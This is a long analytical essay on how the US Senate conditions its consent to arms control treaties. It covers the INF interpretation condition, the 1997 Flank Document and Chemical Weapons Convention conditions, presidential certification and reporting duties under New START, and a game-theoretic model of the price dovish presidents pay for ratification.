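Pell had the better argument on the INF Treaty itself, because Reagan ratified it first and objected to the condition nine days later. The claim that the condition also governed other treaties was weaker, because a 1988 resolution could state the Senate's view of the Constitution but could not add a term to the consent the Senate gave the ABM Treaty in 1972.

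Reagan's position differed fairly little from the Senate's in practice. He accepted that authoritative statements bind a president if they were part of the basis for the Senate's consent, and he promised not to change the interpretation his officials had presented. He and the Senate disagreed mainly about whether anyone must prove that senators had relied on a statement.

### The Flank Document of 1997

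The Clinton administration used the condition in a way the condition's sponsors had not intended. Clause C allows a new interpretation by statute, which needs only a simple majority in each house. In a November 1996 memorandum, the Justice Department cited this clause to support the view that Congress could authorize a president to change an arms control treaty substantially without a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

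The Senate got its chance to answer with a treaty on conventional forces in Europe (CFE). The 1990 treaty limited tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment, with special limits on the northern and southern "flanks," where Soviet forces might have gathered near Norway or Turkey. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia argued that the flank limits no longer suited its security and threatened to violate them. In May 1996 the 30 parties signed the Flank Document, which shrank the restricted zone and gave Russia until 1999 to meet the limits there.

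Clinton's officials first thought they could approve the flank agreement to the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty without the Senate. The Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, pressed Clinton to submit it, and Clinton did so on 7 April 1997. All 30 parties were due to approve it by 15 May.

The Congressional Record (1997) contains the resolution that followed. Condition 8 affirmed that the principles of the INF condition apply "to all treaties," which the Senate declared again in the New START resolution. Condition 8 also ruled out the Justice Department's reading of clause C.

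Condition 9 concerned a separate treaty, the ABM Treaty. Clinton planned to let as many as four former Soviet republics take the Soviet Union's place in it, and he had refused to submit this change to the Senate. Before the United States could complete its ratification of the Flank Document, Condition 9 required him to certify that he would submit to the Senate any agreement that added parties to the ABM Treaty or changed its geographic scope.

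Many Republicans wanted missile defenses that the ABM Treaty restricted. John Warner of Virginia argued that adding parties to the treaty was a substantive change because each new party could block amendments the United States might need. Biden, who had defended the Senate's treaty powers in 1988, now argued that the president should decide which countries inherit a treaty. He also pointed out that the Senate was not demanding the same vote on the parties to CFE, a treaty it supported. Each side cited a Congressional Research Service opinion in its favor.

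Lott reminded the Senate that Byrd and Biden had used the INF resolution in the same way, to settle an ABM dispute. The administration offered to accept nonbinding language along with a letter from the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright. Lott refused because the letter would have denied the right the Senate was asserting. Biden said he did not have the votes to remove the ABM condition, Condition 9. The resolution passed 100 to 0 on 14 May, a day before the deadline. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, objected to Condition 9 but voted for the resolution after the administration advised him to support the treaty and leave the condition to be dealt with later, so the tally is little evidence of how many senators liked the condition.

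Its effect reached well beyond conventional forces. The Duma later made START II depend on the missile defense agreements of 1997, which included the agreement on new parties. Clinton had already agreed to submit another of them, on the line between permitted and prohibited defenses, to the Senate. Both therefore needed a two-thirds vote in a chamber that Republicans controlled.

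## The Chemical Weapons Convention and Jesse Helms's conditions

The Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention was much harder than the unanimous vote on the Flank Document three weeks later. Biden spent much of that spring negotiating over the convention with Jesse Helms, the Foreign Relations chairman.

Besides banning chemical weapons, the Convention requires members to declare their weapons plants, their storage sites and the civilian factories that handle the relevant chemicals. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any place on the suspected member's territory, declared or not.

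In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, so the Convention did not require the United States to give up any weapons it meant to keep. Opponents worried about foreign inspectors in American factories, and about countries that would stay out or would join and cheat.

The Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. In the Senate debate, Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, listed the consequences of missing that date (Congressional Record, 1997). The United States would have no seat for at least a year on the OPCW's executive council, which was about to settle how inspections would work. The OPCW would hire no American inspectors. Exporters of certain chemicals would need extra certificates at once and would face a trade ban after three years. Wellstone said the chemical industry could lose up to $600 million in sales.

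The deadline gave both sides leverage. Clinton needed Republican leaders to schedule a vote in time, and they could ask for something in return. But if they let the date pass, they would have to answer for the lost sales and for leaving the United States outside the treaty, alongside Iraq and Libya. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, thought some opponents had realized this was a bad position for a party with elections the next year.

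### The vote that Clinton called off

George H. W. Bush's administration signed the Convention in January 1993, and Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Democrats controlled the Senate for another year without voting on it, as Lott later pointed out. After Republicans took over, Democrats filibustered a State Department bill in late 1995 until Republicans agreed that Helms's committee would report the Convention by the end of April 1996. The committee did so by 13 votes to 5, with a resolution of ratification that contained 7 conditions and 11 declarations.

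Democrats used the same tactic in June 1996, six days after Lott became majority leader, and won a promise of a floor vote by mid-September. Although the minority could not schedule a treaty vote, it could delay defense bills that the majority wanted.

Opponents used the summer to build their case. The White House declassified several intelligence judgments on 10 September at Lott's request. In one from 1993, analysts called their ability to monitor compliance "severely limited and likely to remain so for the rest of the decade." In another, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the Convention would not have prevented the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

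Two days later Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked Lott to cancel the vote. Helms and Lott both said he did so because Clinton did not have the votes. Lott said he would have voted no. When that Congress ended, the Convention went back to Helms's committee.

### What Clinton gave to reach the floor

Helms could now hold the Convention past its deadline by doing nothing, and Republicans told Clinton what they wanted first. On 8 January 1997 Lott wrote that it would be very difficult to act on the Convention until Clinton dealt with three agreements he had not submitted to the Senate: the Flank Document and two changes to the ABM Treaty. In a letter of 29 January, Helms put UN reform and other Republican priorities ahead of the Convention. Lott wrote again on 18 March, complaining that he had received no reply and adding that the administration owed Helms a plan to reorganize the foreign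 affairs agencies. Until it arrived, he wrote, Helms was "unlikely to consider next steps in the CWC process."

By the day of the final vote, Republicans had obtained a good deal of this.

| Republican request | Position on 24 April 1997 |
|---|---|
| Submit the Flank Document | Clinton had submitted it |
| Submit the ABM agreement on permitted defenses | Clinton had agreed to submit it |
| Submit the ABM agreement on new parties | Clinton still refused |
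| Reorganize the foreign affairs agencies | Clinton had agreed to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the U.S. Information Agency, and to move many functions of the foreign aid agency into the State Department |
| Reform the United Nations | Members of both parties had begun talks from a Republican draft, without a settlement |
| Vote on a separate chemical weapons bill by Jon Kyl | The Senate had passed it on 17 April |

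Lott told the Senate that the linkage was "not a quid pro quo but a simple statement of reality," and called the other matters "parallel issues." Even so, there is strong evidence that the reorganization was part of a trade. About a year earlier, Clinton had vetoed a bill that would have dismantled one of the agencies. After Lott told him in writing that Helms was waiting for the reorganization, Clinton accepted a larger change in the same week that the Senate agreed how to bring the Convention to a vote.

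It is less clear how much Republican pressure mattered to the other items. The White House had its own reasons to submit the Flank Document, which also had a deadline and supported negotiations on NATO's enlargement. On the United Nations, Republicans had won only a serious discussion. Lott gave much of the credit for the reorganization to Madeleine Albright, the new secretary of state, who may have wanted some of the changes anyway. The letters show that Republicans linked these matters to the Convention, but not what Clinton would have done without the pressure.

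Clinton's concessions did not win Helms's vote. Helms opened the floor debate by denouncing the treaty (Congressional Record, 1997), and Biden said that, as far as he knew, Helms had never voted for an arms control agreement. But Clinton needed Helms to release the treaty, and Lott thanked Helms for doing so: "Without his cooperation, we would not be here today."

On 17 April, Republicans and Democrats settled the terms of the debate in an agreement that needed the consent of all 100 senators. The Senate would discharge the committee, skip the usual report and debate for about ten hours. It would start from Helms's draft of the resolution, which contained 33 conditions. Treaty supporters could move to strike five of them but could not propose milder versions. Leahy complained about the missing report but did not object to the agreement.

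### The 28 agreed conditions

Biden spent many hours negotiating in Helms's office, while Robert Bell of the National Security Council staff represented the White House in talks with Lott's group of senators. The negotiators agreed on 28 conditions, which appear in the Congressional Record's *Senate Executive Resolution 75* (1997).

The negotiators had to write conditions rather than reservations because Article XXII of the Convention forbids reservations to its articles. Senators resented this ban. Condition 1 required Clinton to inform the other members that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations anyway, and in Condition 17 senators urged American negotiators never to accept such a ban again. But the Senate attached no reservations to the Convention. It kept to demands that the president could meet, almost all of which concerned what the United States would do.

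| Purpose | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting costs | 2, 3, 4, 14, 20, 22 | Caps the annual American assessment at $25 million, adjusted for inflation, with some exceptions |
| Inspections and warrants | 18, 21, 28 | Requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner refuses entry |
| Business secrets | 9, 16, 23 | Withholds half of the American contribution if an OPCW employee leaks a company's secrets, causes it losses and keeps immunity from lawsuits |
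| Intelligence sharing | 5 | Bars giving intelligence to the OPCW until the United States has procedures to protect its sources |
| Export controls and foreign assistance | 7, 15 | Requires certification that members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical exports, will keep those controls |
| Riot control agents | 26 | Protects the use of tear gas in several kinds of military operation |
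| Military defenses and deterrence | 8, 11 | Keeps the Army Chemical School under a general's oversight |
| Cheating by other members | 10, 13 | Requires the president to seek the Senate's support for staying in if a serious violation lasts more than a year |
| Powers of the Senate and the Constitution | 1, 6, 12, 17, 24, 25 | Repeats that the INF condition on interpretation applies to all treaties |
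| Other | 19, 27 | Requires the president to explore alternative ways of destroying American weapons |

Helms seems to have valued the concession on tear gas most. Republicans feared that the Convention would stop soldiers from using tear gas to rescue downed pilots, or against enemies who hid behind civilians, and the Clinton administration had long interpreted the treaty as banning such uses. Helms said that if the administration had not yielded, "this treaty would never have come to the floor." Condition 26 also forbade any change to Executive Order 11850, which Ford had issued in April 1975 to set out his policy on tear gas and herbicides, after his bargain with the Senate over the Geneva Protocol. Senators used the Convention to preserve the terms of that deal 22 years later.

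Some of the other conditions demanded little of Clinton. In Condition 19 the Senate found, almost word for word as the Defense Intelligence Agency had written, that the Convention would not have prevented the Tokyo attack. This put an opponents' talking point into the resolution but required no action. The limits on money were more serious. Condition 14 ruled out American guarantees to pay for destroying Russian weapons in exchange for Russian ratification, and Condition 2 made every payment depend on Congress.

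Lott considered Condition 10 especially important. It required the president to certify each year, country by country, which of the states under close intelligence watch were complying. Lott believed that arms control officials had been reluctant to find violations and that the condition put the burden of proof on them.

### The five contested conditions

On 23 April the Senate rejected Helms's complete draft by voice vote. It then reconsidered the draft, as both sides had arranged, and adopted 28 of its conditions together, according to the Congressional Record (1997). The next day Biden moved to strike the remaining five, one at a time.

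Removing a condition took a simple majority, so the Senate's 45 Democrats needed only six Republicans, but they would need 22 to approve the treaty. Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, said he would vote for the Convention with all 33 conditions but would reconsider if the Senate removed any of the key ones. Removing one could therefore lose Clinton a vote for the treaty.

Clinton's officials and allies called four of the conditions "killers." Each barred him from completing ratification until he certified something he could not certify by 29 April, and perhaps not ever. Richard Lugar, the treaty's leading Republican supporter, went through them in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1997).

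**Russia (Condition 29).** Clinton would have had to certify that Russia had ratified the Convention and was complying with it, and that an earlier agreement with Russia to destroy chemical weapons was making progress. Kyl argued that a ban without Russia, which had declared 40,000 tons of chemical agent, would miss most of the world's known stocks. Lugar replied that the condition would let hardliners in the Duma decide whether the United States could join. He quoted Vil Mirzayanov, a scientist who had exposed the Soviet chemical weapons program and thought American ratification was crucial to getting Russia to act. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, pointed out that senators had heard the same argument about START II, which Russia still had not ratified. This time Russia did ratify, in November 1997.

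Condition 30 would have kept the United States out of the convention until Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, North Korea, China and all state sponsors of terrorism had joined. Its supporters said the countries most likely to use chemical weapons were the ones that mattered. Biden noticed that the same senators thought the treaty would be worthless even if those countries joined, and concluded that they would oppose it either way. The Senate struck the condition 71 to 29, with 26 Republicans voting with all the Democrats. North Korea has never joined the convention, so the condition would have kept the United States out for decades.

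Condition 31 would have required the president to reject all inspectors from state sponsors of terrorism and from countries that had recently violated American nonproliferation law. It would not have stopped ratification, as Lott, who hoped to save it, pointed out. Supporters of the treaty objected that the United States could already reject individual inspectors each year, and that other countries would retaliate by barring American inspectors.

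Article X of the Convention provides for helping members who face chemical attack, and Article XI encourages trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Helms called these articles "poisons for peace." He predicted that Russia or China would cite them to justify building a chemical plant in Iran, much as Russia used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to justify selling reactors. Supporters answered that Article I forbids helping anyone to acquire chemical weapons, and that Condition 15 limited American help for countries such as Iran to medical supplies. Helms replied that the limit on American help would not stop other members from sharing their technology. He was right about that, but his remedy, Condition 32, required the members to delete Article X and rewrite Article XI. More than 160 countries had signed the Convention, and any one member could veto an amendment.

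**Verification (Condition 33).** Clinton would have had to certify that American intelligence could detect a violation involving one metric ton of chemical agent within a year and with high confidence. Lott defended this as the standard that earlier administrations had applied to arms control. The intelligence agencies had already said they could not meet it. Supporters thought the treaty should be compared with having no inspections at all, since the agencies had to look for hidden weapons either way.

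The Senate removed all five.

### Dole, Clinton's letter and Lott's vote

Bob Dole, the Republican presidential nominee in 1996, endorsed the Convention on 23 April. Biden said Dole had concluded that the agreed conditions sufficiently corrected the treaty's defects. Biden had also heard that Dole had run into Edward Rowny, a retired general who had advised Reagan and Bush on arms control, at the Watergate.

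The next morning the senators met for more than two hours in closed session. Lott also received a letter from Clinton about Articles X and XI, which Lott had raised with the administration the previous Sunday. Clinton reported that all 30 countries in the Australia Group had confirmed that they would keep their export controls, as Condition 7 required. He also named three circumstances in which he would consider leaving the Convention:

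- Another member used Article X to share protective equipment in a way that seriously weakened American defenses.
- Members used Article XI to justify chemical sales that undermined the Australia Group.
- Transfers under either article endangered American security by spreading chemical weapons.

Lott told the Senate that Clinton's letter was a promise to withdraw. Clinton had written only that he would "be prepared to withdraw," in consultation with Congress, which left the decision with him. Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, said one could argue both sides of the issue from the letter alone. But the letter gave Lott an answer to the problem that Condition 32 had raised, and no other government had to agree to it. The Senate treated McCain's objection to the New START preamble in much the same way in 2010.

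Lott announced his support after the vote on Condition 30, which he had voted to keep. He still doubted that the treaty was verifiable and thought the United States only "marginally better off with it than without it." His reasons for voting yes included the advice of senior military commanders and the credibility of two presidents who had committed the country to the treaty. He also said the 28 conditions addressed concerns that had led him to oppose it in September. His is the best-documented case of a vote that changed during the bargaining, although the deadline had also become much more pressing since September.

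The Senate consented that evening by 74 votes to 26, seven more than Clinton needed. At least three senators who had wanted to keep Condition 30 voted for the treaty without it. The United States completed its ratification the next day, four days before the deadline.

### Whether the American terms weakened inspections

Supporters defeated Condition 31 partly by warning that other countries would copy it. Critics of the final terms make the same argument against conditions the administration accepted. Condition 18, for example, requires that samples collected in the United States stay there for analysis. If Iran or Russia imposed the same rule, foreign laboratories could not check samples taken in those countries, and the results would be harder to trust.

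Congress went further in the law it passed in October 1998 to implement the Convention. The law repeats the rule on samples and lets the president refuse an inspection that he determines may threaten national security. The Convention lets a country shield sensitive equipment and documents during a challenge inspection, but not turn inspectors away. The critics argue that the United States has claimed an exemption it would not want others to have, and has made it harder to object if they claim it.

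Defenders reply that inspections had to respect the Constitution and protect American companies. Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, warned that foreign inspectors could carry off trade secrets from firms that had never made weapons. Helms pointed out that American police need a warrant to search a business. This is a good defense of Condition 28, which allows inspections but requires the government to get a warrant when an owner objects. For routine visits, an administrative warrant is enough. Warrants for challenge inspections are harder to get, because a judge must find probable cause, and another government's suspicions may rest on intelligence it will not disclose.

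The constitutional argument does not explain the rule on samples or the president's power to refuse inspections. A warrant can authorize inspectors to take a sample without settling where a laboratory analyzes it. Condition 18, which set the rule on samples, was one of the 28 conditions in the package that won the Senate's consent, but Congress added the power to refuse inspections eighteen months after the Senate voted.

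## Certifications and reports the president owes after ratification

Many of the 28 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention required the president to certify a fact or report on one. A complete condition of this type names the fact, a deadline, the official who must certify it and a consequence if he cannot. Condition 3 in the resolution that the U.S. Senate (1997) adopted has all of these. It gave the president 240 days after ratifying to certify that the OPCW had an independent office to audit and investigate its work. Until he did so, the United States had to withhold half its annual contribution. (The Senate exempted the organization's first year, so the penalty could not apply before the end of April 1998.)

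Most of the yearly duties have weaker sanctions. The New START duties in this table come from the resolution in the Congressional Record.

| Yearly duty | Due | If the president cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, Condition 7: certify that the Australia Group's export controls are as strong as in April 1997 | Once a year | He consults the Senate to obtain a resolution of continued adherence |
| Convention, Condition 9: certify that limits on the most tightly controlled chemicals do not significantly harm American firms | 1 January | Nothing specified |
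| Convention, Condition 10: certify which countries under close intelligence watch are complying | 1 January | He explains each doubtful case and the American response |
| New START, Condition 2: certify that the United States can monitor Russian compliance | Once a year | Nothing specified |
| New START, Condition 10: certify that Russia is complying | 31 January | He discusses the violations in detail |
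| New START, Condition 12: report steps toward an agreement on tactical weapons | Once a year | He explains why there is no agreement |

The Senate has more leverage over certifications due before ratification, because the president cannot properly ratify the treaty without them. A few duties have no set date and apply only if the president concludes that another party is cheating.

The president can delegate some of these duties but not others. Condition 5 on the Chemical Weapons Convention barred him from delegating his duty to certify that the OPCW could protect American intelligence. Obama delegated the annual New START report to the secretary of state in November 2011, and six weeks later the secretary passed it to an under secretary.

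### What Clinton certified on 25 April 1997

Clinton's *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) gave Congress certifications under eight conditions the day after the Senate voted. He could certify so quickly because the Senate had struck the conditions he could not meet. Some of the remaining conditions were close to formalities because the Convention had not yet taken effect and the OPCW did not yet exist. He certified that the Convention was not significantly harming American chemical and biotechnology firms, and he reported that the United States had no cost-sharing arrangements with the OPCW.

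Three of the certifications committed the executive branch to more.

**Export controls (Condition 7).** Clinton certified that the Australia Group's members would keep their export controls, as he had told Lott in his letter. The resolution required these assurances to come from officials with authority to speak for their governments and ruled out diplomats posted to the United States. American officials therefore had to get a commitment from every member government before Clinton could ratify.

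**Tear gas (Condition 26).** Clinton certified that the Convention did not restrict American use of tear gas, even against combatants, in peacetime operations near a war in which the United States was not fighting, or in peacekeeping where the host country or the UN Security Council had authorized force. He added that American forces in these situations were not fighting on a scale that would trigger the laws of war. This statement excluded wars in which the United States was a party from the certification, and was probably his lawyers' way of reconciling it with the Convention's ban on riot control agents "as a method of warfare."

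**Destroying the stockpile (Condition 27).** Clinton certified that he had agreed to explore alternatives to burning the American weapons, that the Convention's deadline of 29 April 2007 would replace the end-of-2004 deadline in American law, and that he would consult Congress about requesting an extension if he found a safer method that would take too long. The OPCW finished overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles only in 2023, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, and the last of them were American. Because the certification allowed for an extension, the delay did not make it false, but it did little to hold later presidents to the date.

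### The Convention's yearly report

Condition 10 imposes the most demanding of the Convention's yearly duties. For each country the president cannot certify as compliant, he must assess the military significance of the problem and list what the United States has done about it, including any request for a challenge inspection. A country that drops off the intelligence agencies' watch list stays in the report until the president has certified it for two years, so officials cannot remove a suspect country just by changing their priorities.

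The State Department has not kept to the 1 January deadline. Its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022) covers 2021 and is dated April. The 2024 edition, which covers 2023, also came out in April. The delay is partly due to the deadline, which falls the day after the end of the calendar year that the report must cover.

A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress*, requires the president to send a general report on arms control the same month, by April 15. The State Department probably prepares the two reports together. For the general report, it relies on facts from the intelligence agencies and needs the agreement of the director of national intelligence (U.S. State Department, 2025).

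The delay gives senators somewhat less timely information, but this matters less than it would for a treaty with a single rival, because the Convention had 193 members in December 2025 and doubts about compliance develop over years.

### Duties that wait for a violation

The START II resolution, which the Senate adopted in January 1996, began with a condition on noncompliance. According to Claiborne Pell's summary in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with the Russian Federation on Further Reduction and Limitation* (1995), the Senate would treat a violation as "a most serious matter," and the president would have to take specified steps toward both the Senate and the violator. The condition covered violations of START I, which was already in force, as well as START II. START II never took effect, so Russia never had to comply with it. It is unclear whether a president would have owed the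 Senate anything over a START I violation, since the condition was attached to a different treaty.

The Convention's Condition 13 has a similar structure. If the president determines that "persuasive information" shows a member keeping a chemical weapons production capability or developing new agents, he must report to the Senate, urgently seek a challenge inspection, and seek a meeting at the highest diplomatic level. He does not have to seek the Senate's support for staying in the Convention until a year has passed.

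New START's Condition 1 also depends on the president's own determination, and sets a higher threshold. Russia's conduct must "threaten the national security interests of the United States" before the president has to consult the Senate, seek a top-level meeting and report whether staying in the treaty still makes sense. Condition 13 appears to require such a finding only for violations other than production and new agents.

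Under Condition 4, a president who determined that Russia intended to break out of New START's limits had to tell two Senate committees immediately, so that they could consider whether the United States should withdraw. An administration could therefore report violations for years without triggering either condition.

### The New START reports after Russia refused inspections

The United States and Russia agreed to suspend New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. On 8 August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and the next day Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in a journal of international law. Russia argued that visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States, which the State Department denied. In November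 Russia called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty.

The State Department sent its next annual report on 31 January 2023, the day it was due. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the department refused for the first time to certify Russia's compliance. But the department found no threat to national security, the Arms Control Association reported, and an official said Russia could easily remedy both violations.

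Three weeks later Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He blamed American policy toward Ukraine, and there is no sign that the report caused his decision. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, so it counted each missed notification and data update as a further violation. It also withheld American data and notifications in response.

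The Senate had required details of each side's reductions under New START. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), sent in January 2025 ahead of its deadline, could list the American missiles eliminated in 2024 but had no figures for Russia. Russia had last declared its total in September 2022, at 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limit in 2024, but thought it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year.

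Inspections would have helped answer this question. Up to ten times a year, American inspectors could visit a missile or submarine base, receive the warhead count for every deployed missile there, then choose one missile and count its warheads themselves. The department admitted that satellites could not replace inspections, but added that inspections would not have removed all doubt.

The administration then wrote that it "does not determine" that Russia's noncompliance threatened national security. Condition 1 applies only after such a determination, so the administration did not owe the Senate consultation or a report on whether to stay in the treaty. In an earlier report, quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, the State Department promised to consult senators if the administration made that determination.

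This was defensible as a military judgment, because a few extra warheads would not have changed the balance between two very large arsenals. But it fits awkwardly with Condition 2, in which the Senate had recorded its view that being unable to monitor Russian compliance would itself threaten national security. That statement was only the sense of the Senate, and the department could argue that ruling out large-scale cheating counted as monitoring.

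### Tactical weapons talks

Under Condition 12, the United States had until 5 February 2012 to seek talks with Russia on tactical weapons. In late December 2011 Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the government was in a "homework period" and not yet ready to negotiate, according to RIA Novosti's *U.S. preparing for tactical nuclear cuts in future arms deal with Russia* (2011). Congress repeated the request in the defense authorization act for 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

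American and Russian officials discussed possible limits in 2020, and Biden's officials raised the subject again in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) concludes that the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits. Each was following the Senate's 2010 guidance, but Russia also wanted to discuss missile defense and other weapons.

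### When a certification is late, hedged or wrong

The Senate cannot take back its consent once the president has ratified a treaty, and there is no penalty for submitting either annual compliance report late. Senators can still hold hearings, block nominees or cut funds, though withholding American dues from the OPCW also weakens its inspections.

The conditions usually allow a president to give a qualified answer. New START's Condition 10 accepted either a certification or "a detailed discussion of any noncompliance," so a president who could not certify could meet the condition by explaining why. The conditions on the Convention that call for a Senate resolution on staying in do not specify what happens if the Senate votes against it or never votes. They require the president to consult but not to withdraw.

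A wrong certification is hard to catch, because the executive branch holds most of the evidence. The Convention's Condition 10 partly addresses this by requiring a separate yearly report from the head of the CIA on how confident the agencies are in each monitoring task, which senators can compare with the president's report. Russia's refusal of inspections weakened that sort of check for New START. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank critical of the treaty, called a State Department official's remark that there was no evidence of Russian noncompliance "wholly misleading" if the United States could not monitor compliance. The department's January 2025 report was more careful than the official's remark, which is some evidence that a formal duty to certify makes officials more careful about what they say.

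### Constraint or cover

On the most skeptical reading, these certifications and reports exist mainly to give senators a reason to vote yes. Clinton met eight conditions in a day, and Lott cited the agreed conditions in explaining why he changed his mind. After the 2023 report, the Heritage Foundation's *The Russians Aren’t Complying With the New START Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* approved of shaming Russia but asked what Biden was "really going to do about it."

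Senators mostly used the report to support positions they already held. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who had voted against New START, joined three other Republicans in calling for nuclear modernization and criticizing Biden for extending the treaty in 2021. Bob Menendez, Jack Reed and Mark Warner, Democrats who had voted for the treaty, defended arms control but warned that Russian compliance would be "critical to Senate consideration of any future strategic arms control treaty."

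The case that these conditions constrain the president is strongest before ratification. Without Condition 7, the Australia Group's members might never have given written or spoken assurances at that level, since some of them could have seen no need. After ratification, the conditions mostly affect what the public and the Senate know. In *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, argues that the reports let Congress test the administration's thinking in private briefings and influence policy, but it does not identify a decision that changed as a result. Its claim about information is easier to support, because the State Department published unclassified versions of the reports every year. Without the reporting requirement, a department that wanted to save the treaty would have had less reason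 to announce Russia's violations on a fixed date.

The duties ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to write new ones into the annual defense bill, including a report on how Russia and China would likely react, due before any increase above the treaty's limits. Ordinary legislation would need only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and it would not lapse with a treaty. The general April report is required by ordinary legislation, so it is still due.

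## A model of why some presidents pay more for Senate consent

Reporting duties are a small concession for a president, and both George W. Bush and Obama accepted them for their treaties with Russia. Obama also promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons and the plants that make them, while Bush promised no weapons money for the Moscow Treaty. Yet the Senate approved Bush's treaty with no votes against, while 26 senators voted against Obama's.

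A common explanation is that "only Nixon could go to China," though this is too strong, since Democratic presidents have also won consent to arms treaties. Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so few Americans suspected him of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. By the same reasoning, a hawk, who puts a high value on military strength, can sign an arms treaty that people would distrust from a dove, who would rather spend the money at home. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this idea with survey experiments and found that hawks were better placed domestically to start reconciling with an enemy.

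Kreps and colleagues instead examine what a dove must concede to win Senate consent. They write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could have gone to China as well, but "his ticket would have been more expensive." They call the extra concessions the ratification premium and find that it usually takes the form of weapons or defense spending that the treaty does not limit.

### The players and their moves

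Their model has four players. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal senator casts the vote that decides whether it reaches two-thirds. The endorser is a senator who specializes in defense and knows as much about the other country as the president does. The other country, here called the rival, signs the treaty and then keeps it or cheats.

Each country devotes a share of its resources, *m*, to its military. With *mD* for the United States and *mF* for the rival, each American player's payoff is:

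(1 − *mD*) + *g* · *mD* / (*mD* + *mF*)

The first part is what the country has left for everything else. The fraction is the American share of the two countries' combined military effort, which represents how much the United States gets of whatever they are competing over. The number *g* measures hawkishness, or how much a player values that share compared with spending at home.

The game runs in this order:

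1. Chance determines whether the rival is honest. The president and the endorser learn the answer, but the pivotal senator does not.
2. The president proposes a treaty and may offer the endorser a side payment. The rival accepts if the United States cuts by at least a fixed minimum.
3. The endorser backs the treaty or declines to.
4. The pivotal senator, who has seen the payment and the endorser's decision, votes.
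5. If the treaty passes, the United States makes its cuts. An honest rival does the same, and a cheating one keeps its forces.

A failed treaty hurts a president politically. Senators from the other party may benefit from defeating him, whatever they think of the treaty.

### Why senators doubt a dove

A hawkish president would not agree to give up weapons if he expected the rival to cheat. Senators can therefore infer from his willingness to sign that the treaty is safe, and they don't need an endorser to tell them.

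Some dovish presidents want lower military spending even if the rival does not reciprocate, and they would sign a treaty either way because it gives them political cover. Senators learn nothing about a treaty's safety from such a president's signature. If they approved every treaty he submitted, he would submit unsafe ones, so they must sometimes reject a safe treaty.

An endorser can solve this problem, but defense specialists in the Senate tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. The cuts that satisfy the rival may therefore go deeper than the endorser likes. The president then has to compensate the endorser, reduce the cuts, or risk a vote without an endorsement.

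An endorsement can reassure the pivotal senator even if the president bought it with a side payment. The endorser also loses if the rival cheats, and therefore demands a much larger payment to support an unsafe treaty. The senator can see the size of the payment, so if it is small, she can conclude that the endorser believes the rival is honest.

### An example in numbers

Suppose both countries start with a military effort of 0.20. The rival demands that the United States cut by 0.12, to 0.08. In return, the rival will cut to 0.10 if it is honest and stay at 0.20 if it is not. The endorser also gains 0.10 from denying the president a win, and the table includes this gain in the endorser's payoff without a treaty. The pivotal senator has no such partisan motive.

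| Player | *g* | No treaty | Treaty, honest rival | Treaty, cheating rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Pivotal senator | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| Endorser | 1.2 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.26 |

The president gains 0.11 from the treaty if the rival is honest and 0.08 if it cheats, so he would like to sign either way. The pivotal senator gains only if the rival is honest. Without an endorser, she would vote yes only if she were at least about 59 percent sure of the rival's honesty.

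The endorser asks for 0.05 if the rival is honest and 0.24 if it is not. The president pays 0.05 because he still comes out 0.06 ahead, but he refuses to pay 0.24, which is three times what a treaty with a cheating rival is worth to him. The pivotal senator can therefore trust an endorsement bought for 0.05 as evidence that the rival is honest.

The endorser would support a cut of 0.10 without payment, but the rival demands a larger one, so the president has to pay for the endorsement. If the pivotal senator is less than 59 percent sure, the president could also refuse to pay and risk a no vote. The senator would then have to vote no often enough to discourage a president with a cheating rival from doing the same, and refusing to pay would be worth at most 0.03 on average to a president whose rival is honest.

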